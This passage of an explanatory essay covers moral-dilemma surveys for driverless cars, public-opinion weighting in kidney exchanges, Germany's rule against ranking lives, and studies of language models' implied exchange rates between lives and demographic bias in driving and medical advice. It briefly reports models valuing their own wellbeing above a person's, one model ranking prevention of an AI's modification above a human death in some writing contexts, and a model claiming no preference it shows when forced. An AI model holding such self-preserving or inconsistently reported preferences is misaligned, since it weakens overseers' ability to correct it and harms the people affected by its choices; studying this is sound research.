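The visitors were volunteers. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave their details, 27 percent were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word, but suggest that the sample resembles the people likely to adopt driverless cars early. Early adopters are not the only people affected, however, since the cars can also hit pedestrians who would never buy one.

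The skew may matter less than it seems. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population's sex, age, income and education, only the second-smallest effect changed direction or rank. Both men and women tended to spare women, and both older and younger visitors tended to spare the young. But reweighting can't correct for other factors that lead people to visit such a website.

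The choice of characters introduced assumptions that no reweighting can remove. In their supplementary material, Awad and colleagues describe sorting characters into three levels of "social value", with homeless people and criminals at the bottom, ordinary men and women in the middle, and executives, doctors and pregnant women at the top. They say the levels reflect widespread perceptions and that they do not endorse them. For the published status effect, they compared only homeless people with executives, but they had placed homeless people at the same level as criminals before anyone voted.

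The criminal was easy to recognise because, as Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes, the cartoon showed a bag of stolen money. When characters appeared alone, visitors spared the criminal less often than the dog. Real cars cannot detect a criminal record, and the question invites people to judge what someone deserves instead of how a car should drive. The designers left out race, and none of the 20 characters used a wheelchair. They made a moral decision, probably a wise one, by letting visitors rank people by sex and wealth but not by race or disability.

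The rules for pairing groups also affected the size of the results. The scenarios about age always paired a younger group with an older one. If half of them had instead paired groups of the same age, visitors would have spared one of two younger groups or one of two older groups, so the rate for both ages would have been 50 percent in those scenarios. The overall rate for younger groups would then have been (74.5 + 50) / 2, or about 62 percent, and for older groups 38 percent. The effect would have fallen from 0.49 to about 0.25 even though visitors' preferences were the same. Awad and colleagues expected this halving for age, sex, fitness, status and species, but not for the number of lives. The order of the nine preferences therefore depends partly on the design.

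### When people can ask for equal treatment

The Moral Machine used forced choices, in which people had to pick one of two options and couldn't answer that they were equal. Given a choice between saving a man and saving a woman, someone who slightly prefers saving women and someone who thinks men's lives are worthless would click on the same picture.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the available answers changed people's choices. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey. One version offered only two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The other added the option to treat the lives of both groups equally. When choosing between men and women, 87.7 percent of people given two options saved women, but 97.9 percent of those given the third option chose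 equal treatment. About 80 percent also chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer except when the groups differed in number.

In a published reply, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. One could describe equal treatment just as accurately as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second study, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent now wanted to spare people who were obeying the law over people who were not. The Moral Machine researchers note in their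 reply that the new wording lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

The researchers also had unpublished answers from sliders that volunteers could set after a session, one for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 people, the most common setting for sex and fitness was equal treatment. The same was true for status, even though these people's choices had favoured executives. The settings still clearly favoured the young. Each slider started at a position estimated from the person's earlier choices, which may have kept some people from moving it to the middle.

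Both methods suggest that people don't want cars to rank lives by sex, fitness or wealth, even if forcing them to choose produces such a ranking. The two methods give different results on age, and people's answers may depend on whether they are considering a general policy or have just looked at a cartoon of a child.

### Turning votes into a rule

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) cites Edmond Awad, one of the website's creators, as saying that its original purpose was purely descriptive. But Awad and others also worked on using the answers to automate decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues turned 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million people into a rule that a car could apply in an instant. They intended the rule only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle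 the matter.

They described each option by 23 features, such as the number of people, doctors or dogs involved. For each voter, they estimated a weight for every feature. An option's value to that voter is the sum of its features multiplied by these weights, and the probability that the voter prefers option X to option Z is

P(X over Z) = Φ(value of X − value of Z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50 percent and a difference of 1 into 84 percent. The best estimates are the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely. The researchers then averaged the weights over all voters, and the car picks whichever option has the higher value under the average weights.

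In an invented example, a car can spare either two adults or one child, and three voters weigh only the number of people and whether they are children.

| Voter | Weight per person | Extra weight for a child | Value of sparing two adults | Value of sparing one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Third | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.4 |

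Two of the three voters would probably spare the adults, but the average weights favour the child because the third voter's preference is so strong. Such conflicts seem to be rare in the real data. On 3,000 test cases, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the choice produced by the average weights with the winner of a simulated vote among the individual models. The two matched 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten.

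This shows that averaging the models closely approximates a vote among them, but the models may not represent the voters accurately. Voters gave an average of about 14 answers each, fewer than the 23 weights to be estimated for each voter. In simulations with made-up voters and only ten features, the method picked the right winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4 percent with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of answers and cite later work that reduced the problem by assuming that voters' weights are similar.

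Averaging can also override most voters' wish for equality. Suppose 90 percent of voters want the car to ignore sex, and so answer at random when nothing else differs, while 10 percent always save women. If their weights on being female are 0 and 1 respectively, the average is 0.1, which is above zero, so the car saves the women every time two groups differ only in sex. Similarly, visitors to the Moral Machine spared the older group about a quarter of the time, but a rule that always follows the majority would never spare it if nothing else differed.

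Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether sex and profession should count at all in deciding who dies, and they present their system as a proof of concept. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) has since used the averages as a standard for language models, scoring each model by how far its choices are from those of the website's visitors.

### Public opinion and donated kidneys

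A person who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to give one but is not a match. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. For example, a pair with a type A patient and a type B donor might be able to swap with either of two pairs who have the opposite combination. One of those pairs will be left out, and the standard software chooses between them arbitrarily.

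*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public opinion to break such ties. Its method ranks kidney patients by how often members of the public would choose them, while the Transplant Benefit Score ranks liver patients by predicted survival.

The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which facts about patients should and should not matter. Age was the factor people most often said should matter, in 80 responses, though the question had given age as an example. Habits that affect health came second, with 53, and other aspects of health third, with 44. They dropped everything else, including whether a patient had dependants.

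Another 289 people then compared imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking before diagnosis, and whether they had skin cancer in remission. Two versions of each attribute make eight types of patient, and each person judged all 28 possible pairs. This was a forced choice too, with no option to toss a coin. From the 8,092 answers, the researchers estimated a score for each type using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone chooses patient i over patient j is

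p_i / (p_i + p_j),

where p is a patient's score.

| Age | Alcoholic drinks | Other illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | none | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | none | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | none | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | none | 0.011 |
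| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

According to these scores, about 60 percent of people would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank, since 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) ≈ 0.60.

The adapted software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the sets of swaps that reach that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. In simulations of five years of exchanges, the standard and adapted software both matched about 61.7 percent of pairs, but the adapted version matched patients of the top type nearly twice as often as those of the bottom type. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those whose patient has type O. For these patients, the way the software breaks ties can decide whether they get a kidney.

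Noothigattu and colleagues object to using the scores as measures of value. If 90 percent of people would choose a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues agree, and tested whether this affected their simulated results by replacing the scores with numbers in the same order but almost equal, from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed.

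The size of the scores can still matter in a single case. Suppose the software can help either one patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, or two patients of the second type. The first set's total is higher with the original scores (1.003 against 0.472) but lower with the nearly equal ones (1.993 against 1.998). Nobody in the survey compared sets of patients, so the answers don't settle which result is right.

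The researchers do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their respondents may not have been representative, and they had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. The researchers also note that people's moral judgments are inconsistent.

A study reported in 2024 by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues measured that inconsistency by asking the same people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs of patients, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

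Random changes of mind have a limited effect on a ranking based on many people's answers. If 60 percent of respondents prefer one patient and 15 percent of all answers flip at random, that patient still gets 57 percent of the choices (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15). Random changes have a larger effect on a model of one person built from 14 answers. If a question's wording pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, asking more people won't correct the bias.

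### Do dilemmas tell us anything about driving?

Critics of the Moral Machine argue, much as Roff does about trolley problems, that its dilemmas misrepresent driving because they specify exactly who is ahead and who will die. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich adds that a slow car could probably avoid the crash altogether, while a car going too fast to avoid it probably couldn't be controlled well enough to select who is hit.

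The options were artificial as well. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes another survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this led to the best outcome. Visitors to the Moral Machine couldn't choose that, because the brakes had failed in every scenario.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that a case can be instructive even if it never happens. No gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law helps explain how real gases behave. In the same way, an artificial dilemma can isolate one consideration and show whether it matters. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. An automated car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do this. But it seems permissible for the car just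 to brake, so something else matters too, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die.

Other critics, including Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, say that reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling answers that a car can weigh the value of each outcome by its probability, as in the earlier calculation of when to brake. Dilemmas help to determine the values, and the car's sensors and software supply the probabilities. If braking carries a 10 percent risk of killing a child and swerving carries a 20 percent risk of killing an adult, braking is better unless a child's death counts as more than twice as bad as an adult's. If the car is only 50 percent sure that the figure is a child, a child's death would have to count as more than three times as bad for swerving to be better. In both cases, someone still has to decide how bad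 each death is.

I find these replies convincing as a defence of thought experiments, but they do little to support counting votes. If the motorcyclist case works, it works because it is a counterexample to a principle, and one good counterexample is enough. A philosopher who uses a case this way wants to know why people judge it as they do, whereas the Moral Machine recorded only what they clicked.

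### Can a majority make a ranking right?

Awad and colleagues defend their project on more practical grounds. Ethicists disagree, and even if they agreed, people might refuse to buy or tolerate cars that followed rules they found repugnant. The researchers want policymakers to know what the public thinks but not to be bound by it. For example, a government that gives children no special status should be ready to explain that choice when a car kills a child. Noothigattu and colleagues go further, arguing that without agreed principles, a machine can decide by aggregating people's opinions.

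*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) agrees with Roff that what people prefer may not be what morality requires, and doubts that adding up preferences can change this. A moral relativist could reply that what a society believes to be right is right for that society. As *The Relativistic Car* explains, an action could then be right in one culture and wrong in another. On that view, a car might have to change its priorities when it crosses a border. But even a relativist would need to know what a society believes on the whole, and volunteers' answers to forced-choice questions are weak evidence of that.

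Differences between countries are another reason for caution. Awad and colleagues found that visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured executives over homeless people more strongly. Visitors from nearly all countries favoured women, but less strongly where women's health and survival were worse relative to men's. A carmaker that copied local preferences would give homeless people the least protection in the most unequal countries and favour women least where their health and survival were already worst relative to men's.

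Defenders can fairly answer that engineers and officials are prejudiced too, and that elected governments regularly make rules about life and death. A democratic decision can give a rule authority even if it doesn't make the rule right. But legislatures normally hear from the people who would lose, and constitutions limit what a majority may do to them. Nobody on the website had to listen to an elderly or homeless person before clicking. Freedman and colleagues did set one limit by using only attributes that more people thought should count than thought should not. For a real kidney exchange, they would also want patients, donors and surgeons to take part.

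### Germany's rule against ranking people

In 2017, the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving took a different approach and published a set of rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life in a dilemma, as most visitors to the Moral Machine did. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

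Germany wrote the central part of this into law in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in approved areas. These cars must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

The rule conflicts with Moral Machine participants' strong preference for saving the young but agrees with what most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose. Counting the years a person has left to lose would favor children, but it would also disadvantage people whose lives are shortened by illness or disability, as it does with donated livers.

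A ban on weighing people's lives against each other doesn't regulate how well a car detects them. A car whose detector misses children far more often than adults could comply with the statute, because it never compares a child with anyone. Bigman and Gray suggest that cars can treat lives equally by ignoring features such as age, or by not detecting those features at all. That would work in an unavoidable crash but not when driving past a school, where a car should anticipate that a child may run into the road without looking. The statute's wording seems to allow a car to recognise a child and slow down, provided that it does not use the child's age to choose whom to hit.

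## Do language models value some lives above others?

In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whose lives a machine should save. Researchers now put similar choices to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies train these models in two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. In later training, the company adjusts how the model replies, often using people's ratings of its answers. Developers don't normally specify what a life is worth at either stage, but a model may still favour some groups when it has to choose.

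### From choices to exchange rates

The best-known results come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed a model two short descriptions of events, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". For example, 600 Christians might be saved from terminal illness in one option and 500 Muslims in the other. They asked each question ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour one letter regardless of the option it labels.

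From many such forced choices, they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks it. They let each utility vary at random around a mean μ with a spread σ, so the probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the voting model built from the Moral Machine.

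For each group of people, they then fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of them:

U(N) = a × ln N + b.

The utility of saving N people is a ln N + b, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 1 is 0, b is the utility of saving one person. The slope a measures how strongly the model's utility depends on the number of people saved. The exchange rate between two groups is the number of people in one group whose rescue has the same utility as saving one person in the other.

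Here is a conversion with invented values. Suppose a is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 1.00 for Japan and −0.15 for the United States. Saving one Japanese person then has a utility of 1.00. To match it, the number of Americans must satisfy

0.5 × ln N − 0.15 = 1.00,

which gives ln N = 2.3 and N ≈ 10. The exchange rate is ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The rate depends on the difference in b divided by a, so it compares the model's response to nationality with its response to the number of people. If a were 0.25 and nothing else changed, the rate would be about 100 to one. A model that favours one nationality only slightly can therefore have a very large exchange rate if it barely responds to the number of people. The rate can also vary with that number. If a were 0.6 for Japan and 0.5 for the United States, one Japanese life would still equal 10 American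 lives, but 100 Japanese lives would equal about 2,500, or 25 each.

### What GPT-4o's answers implied

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. In the conference version of their paper, they show the full order of countries, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They say the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

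The researchers also compared how models valued the wellbeing of particular individuals, measured in years of healthy life. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But the question referred to the model as "you", and the model may not have understood that this meant itself. When a critic tested a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, it valued years given to "you" much more than years given to "you (an AI assistant)".

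The models' answers were largely consistent. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o's choices among 500 outcomes. These utilities predicted 92.0 percent of the choices held back for testing, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. The largest models gave circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1 percent of the sets of three outcomes sampled. The utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions, altered the punctuation or renamed the options.

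However, the 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. A model can be very consistent when comparing outcomes that different and still be erratic about whether to save a French person or a German one. The evidence for coherence therefore supports the broad ranking better than it supports any particular exchange rate between nationalities.

### When the model can say that lives are equal

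Bigman and Gray found that most people choose equal treatment when a survey offers it. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether adding a neutral option would also change GPT-4o's answers. They had the model compare every pair of the 11 countries, in both orders, on a four-point scale that forced it to lean towards one country's people and on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

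GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all countries scored the same. Khan and colleagues conclude that the earlier result may reflect the test's design more than any settled bias in the model.

Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer, because their method can detect indifference. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labelled "A". When they changed the sum to $1,000 or $10,000, it showed a consistent preference. They treat always picking "A" as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging the results from both orders turns it into an even split. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between nationalities in this way, its exchange rates would have been near one to one. They were not, so it leaned towards certain countries, even if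 it would have called them equal given the chance.

Someone who values all lives equally might still break ties by habit, for example by always picking the country that comes first in the alphabet. But they would save five Americans over one Japanese person, because that is not a tie. An exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life implies that GPT-4o would tend to save the one Japanese person, so tie-breaking alone can't explain that rate. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings of countries and did not estimate exchange rates. Their result shows that GPT-4o will declare nationalities equal, but not how it would choose between unequal numbers of people if it could also answer "no preference".

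The two findings may also matter in different situations. A chatbot asked whose life is worth more can say that all lives are equal. But software that has to rank patients or rescue requests can't always treat them as equal, and a slight preference could then decide who comes first.

### Rewording the question

Another objection is that the model may have treated the options as two pieces of news rather than as a choice between lives, because the question was which state of the world is preferable. A critic who reran the experiment gives the example of malaria. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from it is good, but news that someone in the United States has recovered is more ambiguous, because it suggests that malaria may be spreading there. One could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria without thinking that Nigerians matter more.

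The critic therefore rewrote each option to state who would be saved and who would die. With this wording, GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to one.

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Both outcomes stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

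Mazeika replied that the malaria example doesn't apply, because people die of terminal illness everywhere. Adding "who would otherwise die" had made little difference to the size of the utilities. But Mazeika agreed that a model has no single utility function and reported that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

The groups are in the same order in both columns, which suggests that the lean does not come only from the original wording, although most of its size does. The critic doubted that the method, given its noise, could distinguish 1.4 from an even rate. A true rate of 1.7 would still be serious in any system that rationed care, but it is far below ten.

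### Changing the task

People usually ask language models to write something, such as an essay or a news article. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the writing task changes which outcomes a model chooses. They gave five models the same pairs of options, either with no task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The 50 outcomes included averting one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions. Each model could reason briefly before choosing and made 122,500 choices in total.

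The broad order barely changed between contexts, with saving a life ranked above receiving money, and money above debt. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated an exchange rate for each pair of outcomes in every context. For the median pair, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest.

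That figure covers all kinds of outcomes, including money, animals and nuclear war. For comparisons between human lives and money, the rate varied by a median factor of 1.89, so the amount of money equivalent to a life could nearly double depending on the task. Dividing the largest of five values by the smallest also measures the gap between the extremes. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55.

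Another problem with reading 2.47 as a change in the number of lives is that Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set at zero. This ratio gives a number of lives only if utility rises in proportion to the number of lives saved, but in Mazeika and colleagues' curve it rises with the logarithm of that number. With a slope of 0.5, doubling utility from 1 to 2 takes 7.4 times as many lives. The study shows that the utilities are unstable, but not how much the rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life would change.

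The rankings of the 14 outcomes that involve only lives are more informative. The table shows how these rankings correlate between contexts.

| Model | Average over pairs of contexts | Least similar pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.80 is weak evidence that a model has stable preferences between regions. If a model always ranked averting a death above adding a year of life, but shuffled the seven regions at random each time, its rankings would still have an average correlation of about 0.75. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored only slightly higher, so their preferences between regions may be close to arbitrary. Mistral's and Claude's seem fairly settled.

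Claude was less consistent when comparing lives with other things. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing a single death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also asked models which of two countries had better "vibes", more beautiful people or a more interesting culture. An earlier audit of GPT-4o mini using such questions had found that it favoured richer countries, whereas GPT-4o favoured poorer ones when asked about saving lives. A model's bias for or against a country may therefore depend on the question. All five models also shifted towards richer countries when they were asked the question without a task. The bare question seems to be a context of its own, although researchers have usually treated it as a neutral baseline.

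If a model's exchange rates between lives depend on the task, its answers to a questionnaire are poor evidence of what it would do in a hospital. This applies equally to an alarming rate of ten to one and a reassuring rate of one to one.

### Newer models

The Center for AI Safety, the research group where Mazeika works, has applied a similar method to models newer than GPT-4o. Its *AI Values Dashboard* covers models released in 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the Center asks them different questions. For countries, it asks whose growing influence the model would welcome and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. For prominent people, one question is "Who do you care about more?" None of the questions is about whose life to save, and none varies the number of people, so the dashboard provides no newer exchange rates over lives.

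It reports scores on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A country that is 100 points ahead of another would win about 64 percent of their comparisons. These scores can't be converted into numbers of lives. A country might get a low score because the model rates its government as untrustworthy, even if the model places no less value on its citizens.

The dashboard also drops refusals instead of counting them as judgments that two people are equal. If a model refuses to compare two people in 90 of 100 attempts and picks the same one in the other ten, its score would depend only on those ten picks, though the refusals are arguably its main answer. The Center for AI Safety also switches off the models' extended reasoning, although Mazeika had found that such reasoning brings exchange rates between lives closer to one.

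A separate, informal test used a similar exchange-rate method to examine how models newer than GPT-4o value people of different races and sexes. Its author found that only one model, Grok 4 Fast, was approximately egalitarian on both race and sex. The doubts about forced choices and wording apply to this test too.

### Do the preferences affect decisions?

An exchange rate matters more if the model acts on it. Mazeika and colleagues took a first step toward testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, so the utilities predict more than choices between "A" and "B". But these questions were hypothetical, and a model may well respond differently to a message that appears to come from a real emergency. According to Trhlik and colleagues,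 later work has linked models' fitted preferences to the advice they give and the requests they refuse.

A more direct approach is to give a model a decision to make, change only the description of the person affected, and see whether the decision changes. This doesn't require any assumption about utilities, and it resembles how researchers study discrimination by people. In an experiment in Portland, Oregon, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had Black and white men try to cross at the same marked crosswalk. Twice as many cars passed the Black men before one stopped, and they waited 32 percent longer than the white men.

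*FairYield* (September 2026) applies this approach to language models, using 3,157 driving scenarios that vary only in who the pedestrian is. In the most striking result, Qwen-3, a Chinese model, stopped for 10 percent of pedestrians described as "paralysed", against a median of around 70 percent. GPT-4o's decisions differed by only about half a point.

At its rates in the test, Qwen-3 would stop for 100 of 1,000 paralysed pedestrians instead of about 700. A difference of half a percentage point would mean stopping for five fewer. GPT-4o, whose answers implied a rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life, treated pedestrians almost equally. The two tests compared different groups, so these results don't contradict each other. Still, a model can evidently have a lopsided exchange rate in one setting without showing large differences in another.

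Qwen-3's result may come from a mistaken prediction about how disabled people move, rather than from giving paralysed people's lives less weight. The model may have taken "paralysed" to mean that the person could not walk into the road, and so predicted that there was no need to stop. Uber's software made a comparable assumption about where pedestrians cross. The person in the wheelchair would be in just as much danger under either explanation. One could test this by stating in every scenario that the pedestrian is already moving into the car's path. If the gap then closed, the mistaken prediction was the cause.

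*FairYield* has other limits. Most of the models it tested were small, and there is no evidence that any of them drives a car. Its image test relied on the models' labels for the people shown. If a model labels blurred figures as old, for example, and also stops less often for them, it will appear to discriminate by age when the cause is the blur. The written scenarios avoid this problem, but they state that a pedestrian is present, and detectors sometimes miss pedestrians.

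### Advice about patients

Medical cases are a more realistic test, because doctors and patients already ask language models for advice. Omar and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. They presented each case in 32 versions with the same clinical details, one with no personal description and 31 that assigned the patient to a social group. They compared more than 1.7 million answers with doctors' judgments and with each model's answers to the version without a description.

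The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI significantly more often for patients labelled as high-income. For those with low or middle incomes, they often suggested only basic tests or none. This looks like the pattern that Obermeyer and colleagues found in American spending data, in which equally ill patients received unequal care. A model trained on many records and articles about that care could learn to make similarly unequal recommendations.

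The results for other groups don't fit a simple ranking of lives. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors thought appropriate. More care is not always better, because an unnecessary procedure carries risks and a psychiatric referral can mean that a doctor has stopped looking for a physical cause.

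As with the anti-poverty payments that Björkegren and colleagues analysed, the rates alone aren't enough to work out how much a model values a patient. A model might send more homeless patients to urgent care because it rates them as more likely to be seriously ill, because it gives more weight to the risk of missing an illness in someone who may not return, or because it repeats a stereotype. To tell these explanations apart, a study would have to follow patients and estimate how much each group gained or lost from the extra tests. The label did change the advice, since the clinical details were kept the same, and that is enough reason for a hospital to check a model before relying on it.

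### Where do the differences come from?

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that these preferences come from the text used in pre-training. They found that models from different companies had increasingly similar utilities as they became more capable, and these companies train on overlapping data. Trhlik and colleagues also point to pre-training, because the writing task affected models from three countries and with different internal designs. On their account, a model learns different attitudes from different kinds of writing, and a request for a Reddit post draws on different attitudes than a request for a school essay.

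Web text could plausibly teach a model to favour lives in poorer countries. Charities often write about the value of saving people there, and rarely ask for donations to treat people in rich countries such as Germany. A model trained on such writing might then rank news that a Nigerian was saved above the same news about a German. This is a conjecture, and neither study traced an exchange rate to particular texts.

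Similarities between models don't show that pre-training is the cause, either, because companies also use similar methods in later training. Raters with similar instructions could push different models in the same direction. They might reward sympathy for disadvantaged groups, or statements that all lives are equal. Rewarding statements of equality could explain why GPT-4o picked "No preference" whenever it could, even though it favored some lives over others when forced to choose.

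Researchers have directly changed only one cause, the form of the question, and they found large effects. Offering a neutral option removed the differences between countries, and stating both outcomes reduced most of them. But the effect of the wording must depend on something the model learned, because a model that treated nationality as irrelevant would have given equal answers to both versions.

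Researchers could separate the effects of the two stages of training by putting the same questions to a model before and after its later training. If the lean appeared only afterwards, the pre-training text alone could not explain it. They could also pre-train small models on different collections of text and then give them identical later training. Mazeika and colleagues' main list consists of chat models, which have been through both stages, so their comparison can't show which stage produced the exchange rates.

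Researchers showed that more training can change a model's choices. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Another language model played the citizens, using six profiles from the US census for each question. The preference data therefore recorded what that model predicted such people would choose, including any mistakes in its predictions. The researchers did not test whether the retrained model would make different decisions about patients or pedestrians.

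## What can better data repair, and what do regulators require?

Further training changed Llama 3.1's answers because the only thing the model lacked was suitable examples. Many of the failures in driving and medicine have other causes, such as a bad proxy or an inadequate sensor, so developers have to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

### More examples, new labels and other sensors

When a group is scarce in the data, the obvious remedy is to record more of its members. The best way to measure the effect is to train the same detector with and without that group. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) did this for face detection. An annotator labelled the apparent ethnicity and sex of people in 16,256 photographs from a widely used collection. The researchers then trained versions of the detector that each left out one ethnic group, keeping the number of training images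 the same, and tested every version on the same pictures. The table shows the share of faces the detector found, averaged over three training runs and several thresholds for how closely a detection had to overlap the labelled face.

| Left out of training | Asian faces found | Black faces found | Indian faces found | White faces found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
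| Black people | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian people | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Leaving Asian or Indian people out of the training data did not make the detector miss more of their faces. It found 92.0 percent of Asian faces after training on none, slightly more than when it had trained on some. Black people were the exception, because the detector missed 16.5 percent of their faces when it trained without them and about 14 percent when it trained with them. Including them helped it find between 22 and 30 more of their faces in every 1,000.

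When the training data included no Black faces, the detection rate for Black people was 7.5 percentage points below the average for the other three groups. Adding Black faces narrowed the gap to 4 to 5 points. The small number of Black people in the dataset doesn't easily explain the remaining gap, because Asian and Indian people were about as scarce, and the detector found them more often than it found White people, who made up 71 percent of the dataset. Moussi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way the detector learns. Poor contrast in some photographs may also contribute. A developer in this position has reason to collect more images of Black faces, but can't count on that to make the error rates equal.

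Targeted collection works best when the developer knows which feature of a group causes the failure. More footage of typical wheelchairs did not help the woman who travels backwards in hers. A small amount of footage of people who move in unexpected directions, with or without wheelchairs, would have helped her more.

Synthetic images can supply some of the missing data. A simulator can show a wheelchair user coming out from behind a van a thousand times, in any light or weather, without endangering anyone. But a programmer has to decide how she moves. If every simulated wheelchair rolls forwards, the images will repeat the assumption that caused the failure. Simulation is therefore more useful for varying a hazard that developers already know about than for discovering a new one. A detector that does well on synthetic people still has to pass a test on real people.

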